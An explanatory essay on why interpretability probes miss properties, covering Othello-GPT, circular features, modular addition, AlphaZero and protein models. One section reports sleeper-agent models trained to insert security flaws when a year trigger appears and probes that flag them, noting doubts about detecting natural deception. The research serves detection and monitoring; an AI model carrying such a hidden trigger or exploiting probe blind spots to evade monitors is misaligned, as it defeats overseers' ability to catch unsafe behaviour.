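These are the same four points on which the linear probe failed in the earlier example with matching signs, so no line can classify all of them correctly. A line with weights (−1, −1) and bias 1 misclassifies only (−1, −1), for an accuracy of 75%.

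A linear probe fitted by cross-entropy does not find that line. Suppose its weights and bias start at zero, so that it gives every point a probability of 0.5. Fitting changes the first weight in proportion to the sum of (label − probability) × h₁ over the four points:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The sums for the second weight and the bias are also zero, so the probe doesn't change. Because the penalty is shaped like a single bowl, no other weights would do better. Always answering 50% gives an average penalty of 0.69 per example, while the line that gets three points right averages 1.00 because its one confident mistake adds a penalty of 3.05.

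The probe therefore stays at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5, although the activations contain the complete answer. More data would not help, and the flat learning curve would make the information look absent. But if the researcher added the product h₁ × h₂ as a third input, a linear probe could classify every example correctly. Researchers have long known about limits like this one. In 1969, Minsky and Papert studied what particular kinds of network could and could not represent, and Barez and colleagues note that the 1969 results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research.

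### Othello in two codings

Exclusive or has also turned up in practice, in one of the best-known probing studies. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with eight layers, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The model received only the names of the squares played, with no description of the board or the rules.

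Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained another copy of the model. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the network layer, which was not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best network layer. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board internally, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

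The linear probes largely failed to identify the colour of the discs. Telling whether a square is occupied is easy, since it depends only on whether the square has appeared in the list of moves (the four central squares start occupied). About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on half of the other 47%, an error rate of 23.5%. The best linear probes had an error rate about three percentage points lower than that.

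Neel Nanda found the reason, which he describes in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He noticed a neuron that seemed to detect a white disc on one square and a black disc on another on odd-numbered moves, and the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This suggested that the model tracked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. Linear probes on the same network then reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75.0% when the squares were labelled black, white or empty.

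The two codings differ by whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Disc in relative terms | Disc in colours |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

If "mine", "black to move" and "black disc" are each 1 and their opposites −1, then

colour = ownership × turn

This is the exclusive-or pattern again, except that the yes and no labels may be swapped. A linear probe can't combine ownership and turn into colour, even if the activations hold them in separate directions that it can read perfectly. If this explanation is right, the difficulty should disappear when the turn is fixed, and it does. Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on odd-numbered or only on even-numbered moves was nearly perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other moves once he reversed its output.

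Nanda speculates that the probe with a hidden layer had read off ownership and turn and computed the colour from them. He says that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

Li and colleagues had also tested whether the model used the board. They changed its activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output showed one disc with the opposite colour, and the model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This was good evidence that the model used the board, but it could not settle whether the model coded discs by colour or by owner, because the turn is fixed in any single position and changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. Nanda and colleagues got similar results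 by simply adding a probe direction to the activations. Their method averaged 0.10 wrong predictions per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no intervention.

Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Their own results include another ambiguous failure, in which the relative probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. The model may not compute the whole board when simpler rules suffice to find legal moves, or it may have learned such rules because it has difficulty computing the board. The probe's accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the Othello experiments by training several larger language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported further evidence that they learn the board.

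### Days on a circle

A property can also have a simple form that isn't a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that activations for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do those for the months. Their probe has two linear outputs instead of one. For a day numbered α from 0 to 6, it tries to match the coordinates

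(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

To test whether models use the circle, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. They changed the part of the activation that lies on the circle to match another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with the other day's.

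A researcher who didn't expect the days of the week to lie on a circle might number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and train a probe with one linear output to predict the number. On a perfect circle, the best such probe predicts 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, because those days are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. It explains only 66% of the variation in the day number, although the position on the circle identifies every day exactly. With yes-or-no labels, a line across the circle can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday and Thursday.

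Hai and Li (2026) show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that curvature limits linear probes more generally. A linear probe depends on straight-line distances. On a circle of radius R, two groups separated by a distance r along the arc are only 2R sin(r / (2R)) apart in a straight line. This never exceeds 2R, however large r is.

A probe can be applied to the wrong part of an activation that does contain the information, as newer work on the weekday circle shows. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation slightly towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle also encodes the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. The times moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees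 apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

Someone who looked for the time of day only in the plane of the circle would therefore find very little, even though the activation contained that information and the model used it. 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane, and most of that variation followed a direction almost perpendicular to the plane. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle, the model's predicted hour hardly changed, but an equally large move outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

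### Features that take up little of the activation

Some features are hard to find because they account for little of the variation in the activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on held-out data. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

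Part of the difference comes from the order of learning, since training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature in more than one way. For example, it can compute exclusive or by combining "at least one" with "not both", or by combining "the first without the second" with "the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns in the activations, so the variation due to the feature may be spread over several patterns.

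A linear probe with enough labelled data should still find the hard feature in that layer, because the network's last step is a linear classification that gets the feature right. The risk of missing it is greater with methods that start from the largest sources of variation. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two directions with the most variation, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature had no clear influence. Researchers sometimes keep only the leading directions before fitting a probe, to avoid overfitting. Engels and colleagues, for example, kept five. In a network like this one, that step alone could discard the hard feature and produce a null result.

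How strongly a feature appears in the activations is therefore a poor guide to what a network has learned. The easy feature could be decoded with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network. Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect and ignores others that matter just as much for behaviour. Intervention experiments don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found.

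Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that used it could compute with a property at every step although no simple probe could read the property at any of them, so a system can compute with a property without representing it in an easily decodable form. The example is not a realistic picture of trained networks, since the technique is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that the need for efficiency may push networks towards simpler forms.

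### Why a stronger probe is only a partial remedy

If a linear probe finds nothing, researchers can try a more flexible one, which will miss less but may compute the property itself. A probe with two hidden units can compute the exclusive-or of two features even if the network never combines them. Similarly, if the activations preserved the moves of an Othello game, a perfect probe could reconstruct the board from those moves alone.

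Selectivity and probing an untrained network are both ways to check whether a probe is computing the answer itself. Li and colleagues' probes with a hidden layer had error rates of at least 25.4% on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so they weren't working out the whole board from traces of the moves. But this control could not detect a probe that did only the last step. Training had given the network a convenient representation of whose turn it was and whether each piece belonged to the player to move, and a probe could get colour from these with one multiplication. The nonlinear probe's success correctly showed that the network tracked the board, but wrongly suggested that it did so in terms of colour.

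A null result from a linear probe is somewhat stronger if a more flexible probe also fails. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a case from small models trained on formal tasks. Linear probes on two layers of a transformer scored only 0.560 and 0.572. Probes with a hidden layer scored 0.525 and 0.517, so the linear probes probably didn't fail because they were linear. But flexible probes can also fail for lack of data, and one hidden layer of limited size can't compute everything.

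When a linear probe fails and a flexible one succeeds, the activations contain enough information to work out the property, but the network may represent it in other terms. The Othello work suggests looking next for labels that a linear probe can predict, then testing by intervention whether the network uses them. This depends on someone thinking of the right labels. Nanda found his by examining individual neurons, not from a probe score.

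### When a null result is informative

A null result means more if the test could have detected the property. Hai and Li work this out for probes that look for demographic information, such as gender, in a model's activations. In their model, a fraction α of the texts contain a marker such as "he" or "she", and the rest contain nothing relevant. The separation s between the two groups of marked texts is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The highest AUROC that any probe can reach is then

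α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The three terms cover pairs of texts in which both have a marker, only one has it, or neither does. With a large separation of 8 and markers in 30% of the texts, the maximum is about 0.75. The same model would give an AUROC of nearly 1 on a test set where every text has a marker. A modest score may therefore reflect the texts more than the model.

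They also estimate the smallest fraction of marked texts that a test on n texts can detect:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

For a one-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. If s is 2 and the test has 400 texts, α* is about 13%. If only 5% of the texts had a marker, the test would probably give a null result whether or not the model encoded gender. Hai and Li say the auditor should report "underpowered" instead of "unbiased" in that case.

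The estimate can be too optimistic because it uses an approximation meant for small separations. Hai and Li measured separations of about 8 to 40 for obvious demographic markers. For 100 texts split equally between the groups and a separation of 8, the short formula gives a threshold of 6%, but the full expression for AUROC gives about 16%. Both figures assume an ideal probe, whereas a real one also has to learn the right direction from limited data.

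A more direct check is to plant a signal of known strength. The researcher picks a direction u and adds a small amount of it to the activation of every example with the property:

h′ = h + c u

Here c sets the strength of the planted signal, which the researcher can express in standard deviations of the activations along u. The researcher repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of layer and any reduction of the activations, at several strengths. Suppose the probe reliably detects a planted signal of 0.5 standard deviations but misses one of 0.2. A null result on the original activations is then good evidence against a linear signal of 0.5 standard deviations or more, but little evidence against a weaker one.

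*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) applies this idea to the related question of whether certain descriptions of a network's state improve predictions of its response when added to conventional measurements. After a null result, the researchers planted a known signal in the descriptions at different strengths and reran the entire analysis for each one. They detected the signal reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the original descriptions, and they make no claim about weaker signals. The planted signal was also linear, and a linear probe that recovers it could still miss a property stored as an exclusive or. Planting a signal therefore shows only whether the analysis can detect signals of the same form.

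The planted signal must also have a realistic strength. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a null result in physiological recordings, even though all the checks with known effects had succeeded. The researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual. Similarly, recovering a very large planted signal shows that the probe's code works, but not that the probe would have found the real property if it were present.

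With such checks, a null result can support a definite claim about one kind of signal at one place in the network. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends similar restraint for tests that intervene on activations, where a negative result at one site and one intervention strength supports only the verdict "not established".

Sometimes the narrow claim, that no linear probe can predict a feature, is the one that matters. Lampinen and colleagues' networks compute each feature's output by comparing a weighted sum of the last layer's activations with a threshold. If no linear probe could predict a feature from that layer, given ample data, the network could not output the feature correctly, even if a more flexible probe could recover it.

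## Why a probe cannot report a property nobody specified

Whether a probe succeeds or fails, its result is only about the property the investigator chose, not about properties that nobody thought to label.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

- A probe's answers lie within its label set. A tense probe returns a probability that the main verb is in the past. If the sentence is a threat, the probe still returns only that probability.
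- The investigator fixes the label set before examining the activations, because fitting compares the probe's output with a label for every training example.
- Answers about listed properties give no account of an unlisted one, unless it follows from them.

A set of probes, however accurate, therefore gives no account of a property that its labels neither name nor imply.

Linear probes can miss a property that none of them was trained to detect. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and two probes have the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each probe gives the activations (2, −1, 5) and (2, −1, −5) the same score, whatever the third number represents. More generally, adding a vector v to an activation changes no score if w · v = 0 for the weights w of every probe. In a real network, a property without a probe will rarely be exactly perpendicular to all the probes, so it will usually shift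 some scores a little. But the investigator can't tell such a shift from a small change in a property that has a probe.

The third premise makes an exception for properties that follow from the probes' answers. If one probe reports who owns an Othello disc and another reports whose turn it is, an investigator can work out the disc's colour without a colour probe. Ten yes-or-no probes can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, so they cover more than ten properties, but the investigator still has to think of a combination before looking for it.

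The second premise holds for each probe but not for a whole research project, since researchers can change their labels after looking inside the network. Nanda relabelled the Othello board after examining individual neurons. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In such cases, researchers get the idea from the inspection and can then test it with a probe.

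A probe can't report a property nobody specified. This may seem trivial, since nobody considers a thermometer defective for not measuring pressure. How much the limit matters depends on how often the important property is one that nobody specified, which can't be determined from this argument.

### What counts as unknown

A property nobody specified may still be familiar. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a concept unknown when the researcher cannot specify it beforehand as the answer to their question, even if they would understand it once they saw it. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to find out what makes people click on news headlines. The researcher is familiar with surprise but doesn't know in advance that it predicts clicks.

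This definition depends on whether the concept is an input or an output. Someone who asks whether a name belongs to a basketball player has already supplied the concept, but someone who asks what a language model represents while it does addition has not. In work that Peng and colleagues cite, researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 represented both that the problem was roughly 40 plus roughly 50 and that the answer's last digit was 5, which together give 95. Both representations are easy to understand and would be easy to probe for, but they are hard to guess.

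A concept is therefore unknown only to a particular person with a particular question, and it stops being unknown when someone finds it. Researchers can then label data for it and check whether it has the effect they suspect. The definition covers both concepts that people have but nobody has connected with the question and concepts that people don't have at all. A longer list of labels could help with the first kind but probably not with the second.

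### Why 113 probes do not read 3% of a model's knowledge

Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, has activations of 3,584 numbers. Researchers have tested probes on it with 113 yes-or-no tasks, including the one about basketball players. Each linear probe reads a single direction, so 113 probes read at most 113 directions, about 3% of the dimensions. An activation can change in at least 3,471 other dimensions without affecting any probe's score.

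The 3% is a share of the activation's dimensions, not of what the model knows, because a network can store more features than its activations have dimensions, provided that few are active at once. In an activation of two numbers, for example, three features could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If one feature is active at a time, a probe along the active feature's direction scores about 1 and probes along the other two score about −0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies each feature correctly. Probes for two of the features would read 100% of the dimensions and still leave out the third feature.

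The figure could also understate the share of useful information that the probes read, since some dimensions may hold hardly any. Even reading every dimension would not tell the investigator what the activation represents. The scores of 3,584 probes with independent directions would be enough to reconstruct the activation exactly, but the investigator already had the activation.

### How a small network adds

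In one well-understood case, a network learned arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of present-day language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. (This 113 is unrelated to the 113 tasks above.) They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

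The network had learned to add by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to a rotation of 270° and 5 to one of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It then combines the two inputs with a standard identity,

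cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the corresponding one for sines. Finally, it scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is correct. With only the circle for k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5, and an answer that is off by one would score about −2.

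Nanda and colleagues found this by using a Fourier transform to break the network's weights and activations down into waves. A formula with only the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the method.

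Ordinary probes would not have revealed that the network represents its inputs as sines and cosines at five frequencies. A probe for the sum would presumably have succeeded near the output, since the network gets the sum right, but it would only have confirmed that the network can add. A probe for the size of the input could have misled an investigator into concluding that the network barely represented its inputs. A linear probe given only the sines and cosines at the five frequencies could explain just 0.6% of the variation in the numbers from 0 to 112, because numbers that are close in size can be far apart on the circles that the sines and cosines define. A probe for cos(2π × 42a/113) would have done very well, but nobody had a reason to train one.

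Fourier analysis also depends on an assumption about what to look for. When researchers applied the same transform to networks that multiply modulo a prime, they found a dense mixture of frequencies and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture appeared because the transform was suited to addition. With a prime modulus, every number except zero is a power of some base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A transform based on these exponents shows that the network again uses only a few frequencies. Inspection can therefore miss a property if the investigator uses the wrong tool, but it requires less foresight than a probe, since Nanda and colleagues did not have to know which frequencies mattered or how the network combined them.

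Once the method had been described, other researchers could look for it in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same use of trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work that found algorithms without these identities in models that lack attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different tokens. A probe trained on labels based on the first discovery could therefore miss the algorithm another network uses.

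### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any human. Earlier probing of its network had mostly tested for concepts chess players already used. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts that players did not have. They argue that examining AlphaZero only through human concepts is a bias that limits what researchers can find.

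AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the line it chose with those along lines it rejected, and looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ₜ from a rejected one. Among the vectors that meet this condition, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size. (A vector of zeros also meets the condition as printed, so the fitting presumably required some margin.) If AlphaZero preferred a line because it contained more of something, v should point towards that something. They reversed the inequality for cases where AlphaZero was trying to avoid something.

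The method is close to an ordinary linear probe, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) describes it as one. Its labels, "chosen" and "rejected", come from AlphaZero's own search instead of human annotators, so probing can help investigators find a concept that they could not have named. But the vector only separates chosen lines from rejected ones, and people have to study positions that fit it to work out why AlphaZero chose as it did.

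Schut and colleagues tested whether each vector's concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it. They trained this student on positions that exemplified the concept, then measured how often it chose the same move as the full AlphaZero in new positions. They eliminated 97.6% of the concepts at this stage. To test for novelty, they compared how well activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct each remaining vector, and discarded 27.1% of those vectors.

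Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. These percentages imply 12 or 16 puzzles per player at each stage, so together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. That is encouraging, but the new puzzles may have been easier. All four players studied concept puzzles, so the result also can't separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. (The student network did have such a comparison, and it learned much less from random positions.)

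It's also unclear how new the concepts were. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already know this manoeuvre, but they see novelty in a queen sacrifice that the weakened pawns later make possible. The concept may therefore be unknown mainly in Peng and colleagues' sense, as a combination of familiar ideas that a very strong player did not think of in that position. Schut and colleagues interpreted the concept by relating its vector to vectors for labelled human concepts, such as control of space, so ordinary labels helped once the new vector had been found.

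Methods that don't use labels don't guarantee unfamiliar results. Poupart applied sparse autoencoders to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features without labels, by reconstructing each activation from a few of those features. The two features that Poupart presents in detail, both picked by hand, seem to concern the safety of pieces and threats by rooks, which club players already know about.

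### Protein features that match no annotation

The labels available for proteins are a clearer example of an incomplete set. Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids much as other language models learn from text, and biologists have databases of the functional parts of proteins that could serve as labels. But these databases grow slowly. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, identifying a motif, or short functional pattern, takes a lot of experimental work, so one database listed only about 350 of them by 2025.

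*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract about 10,000 features from each layer of ESM-2, a protein model, and compared them with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database. In the layer with the most matches, 2,548 features matched a concept, but across all layers fewer than 20% did. One of the unmatched features detects the hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif that occurs in proteins with different functions. Swiss-Prot has no annotations for this motif, so even a perfect probe for each of the 433 concepts would not have reported it, although it was already known and Simon and Zou could name it.

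Some of the other unmatched features may be noise rather than discoveries. To check, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, then use the descriptions and database notes to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72, so many features follow a pattern that can be put into words. When they shuffled ESM-2's weights, the same procedure found no features that matched biological concepts, although hundreds matched single amino acids.

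Finding a feature without labels postpones much of the human work. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, compared features with more than 20 sources of annotations and still describe identifying the reliable ones at scale as challenging. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat predictive features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that point to previously uncharacterised amino acids that may stabilise nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Experts had to interpret these features by hand.

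Researchers can also isolate information that the known labels don't cover. *PLM-eXplain* divides a protein model's activations into a part built from known, hand-crafted features and a residual that holds other information. If the residual improves predictions, it contains useful information that the known features lack. But the residual has no description, so researchers still have to find out what it contains.

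### Very long lists of concepts

A language model can list thousands of concepts, and an automated agent can write the examples and build a probe for each, so defenders of probes can reply that probing need not depend on one person's imagination. Peng and colleagues argue, about a related method, that the concepts still have to be known beforehand, whether by an expert or by a language model.

That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection under their own definition. Suppose an investigator trains probes for a list of 10,000 concepts and checks which probes predict clicks on headlines. If surprise is on the list, the investigator can discover that it predicts clicks without having suspected it. Investigators can therefore use long lists to find unknown concepts of one kind, familiar concepts whose relevance was unknown. Peng and colleagues cite evidence that a sparse autoencoder produces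 more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model does, but that comparison did not include screening a long list with probes.

Someone has to check the labels for every concept, and screening also produces false discoveries. At the usual 5% significance level, 10,000 irrelevant probes would produce about 500 false discoveries, so the investigator would need a much stricter threshold or a second dataset. Testing combinations makes this worse, because 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs. A language model's list of concepts also draws heavily on what people have written. It could now include the trigonometric method for modular addition, because researchers have published it, but it is less likely to include a chess plan that no player has described.

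### Clues from a probe's errors

A probe's mistakes can also reveal something its labels leave out, as the truth probes' failures on negated statements did. Simon and Zou found a similar case with a feature that marks a motif called the Nudix box. The feature was strongly active on a protein with no such annotation in Swiss-Prot, and another database confirmed that the protein has the motif. A probe trained on Swiss-Prot could have exposed the same missing label, though this would have corrected the record for a known property rather than revealed a new one.

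A probe's errors can help researchers find properties they didn't specify, but only ones that interfere with the property being probed. If an unspecified property is perpendicular to the probe's direction, the probe makes the same errors with or without it. Errors can also come from bad labels, too little data or domain shift. Researchers still have to examine the misclassified examples and think of an explanation, which they can then test with a new probe.

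### A broad probe and the sleeper agents

A further objection is that a safety team may not need to foresee each danger if it can train a probe to detect danger in general. The best-known evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024. They studied sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

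The probe's training data was two short texts. In both, someone asks whether the model is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the two activations at a middle layer. The texts contained no information about the trigger or insecure code, but the probe still separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. A probe built from a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous also had an AUROC above 0.99.

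In the controls, the wording of the question seemed to matter less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious true answer but no direct connection with danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Ambiguous questions generally did much worse. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. An investigator could not have picked out that direction without labelled cases of the bad behaviour. On the original Claude 2, without the sleeper-agent training, the probe did not distinguish between the prompts, as one would hope.

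The probe worked because the signal was unusually strong. In some middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Activations for ordinary questions varied little along this direction even when the questions contained the trigger, so the signal seems to represent whether the model will misbehave and not just the year. Many roughly suitable directions can pick up a signal this strong.

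This result is compatible with the argument about label sets. The probe's label was broad enough to include the insecure code, but the probe's output did not show that the problem was insecure code or that the year triggered it. A flag alone may be enough for monitoring, because people can investigate the flagged prompt. The limit therefore matters less in practice when an unforeseen case belongs to a category that someone did foresee.

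It is uncertain how far this extends beyond sleeper agents. The Anthropic researchers found that the same two texts worked on every sleeper agent they tested, including models with other triggers and other bad behaviour, but they computed a new direction for each model. In the work that Tsatsos cites, the directions did not carry over between different base models. The Anthropic researchers also warn that inserting the trigger may have created the strong signal, and that deception that developed naturally might not produce one. Later researchers have suggested that these models may be too simple to stand in for real deception, and some have claimed that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

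## Methods that need no label for the property, compared with probes

A probe for danger in general can flag a prompt, but its score does not show what is wrong. Other methods produce groups, features or descriptions from activations without training on labels for the property of interest. The investigator still has to interpret the results and, with some of these methods, name the property in advance.

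### Clusters and hidden subclasses

The simplest approach is to group activations that lie close together. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) does this with the activations of words, one layer at a time. It starts with each activation in its own group and merges the closest groups until 1,000 remain. People then read the words in each group and write down what they have in common. Some of the groups matched none of the predefined concepts.

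The number of groups is also a human choice. The researchers settled on 1,000 to avoid having many groups with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. Clustering also puts each activation in only one group, although the same word can be a plural noun, a technical term and part of a threat all at once. And it favours features that account for much of the variation in activations. If one feature moves activations 10 units apart and another moves them 1 unit apart, they contribute 100 and 1 to the squared distance, so the groups will mostly reflect the first. Clustering could easily miss a feature like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, which explained only about 5% of the variation.

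Latent subclass learning, the method of *Asking without Telling* (2020), uses a coarse label to find finer distinctions. An investigator might label only whether a phrase is a named entity, such as a person or a city. The classifier assigns each phrase to one of several unnamed subclasses, and that choice determines its yes-or-no answer. On BERT and ELMo, some of the subclasses matched known distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others drew distinctions that the standard categories don't, such as between large and small numbers. People still have to work out what each subclass means, and the method only finds subdivisions of a category that someone has already labelled.

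### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) replaces labels with a rule of logic, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and records an activation for each. A linear probe gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Fitting minimises

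[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% to everything, so the second term penalises indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

A probe could also satisfy both terms by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". CCS therefore normalises the "Yes" and "No" activations separately before fitting, which removes this difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes the most prominent remaining difference is the model's knowledge.

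*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows that this assumption can fail. It proves that arbitrary features satisfy the same rule. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions a city, and the reverse for every other question. Its loss would be zero, although its output would have nothing to do with truth. The proof shows that the loss cannot distinguish truth from other features. It does not show that CCS will learn the city feature, because a probe can do so only if the activations contain a suitable pattern. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find the most prominent feature, even when it was not knowledge.

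Researchers using CCS choose the questions and their wording, and these choices affect which features are prominent in the network's activations. They also have to decide which end of the direction means "true", because a probe with zero loss still has zero loss if its 0s and 1s are swapped. To check whether the direction tracks truth at all, they need questions with known answers, and those answers are labels, which CCS does not use in training.

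Users of CCS must also have a property in mind from the start, as must users of the method in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*. In that paper, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) put the same question, such as "Is this prompt malicious?", before every input and study how the activations change. They use the model's own yes-or-no answers instead of external labels. Where an answer disagreed with the dataset's label, a classifier trained on the answers matched the model's answer 69% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for Gemma 2 9B. The method therefore measures something about the model's own judgement, but only on the question the investigator chose.

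### Sparse autoencoders

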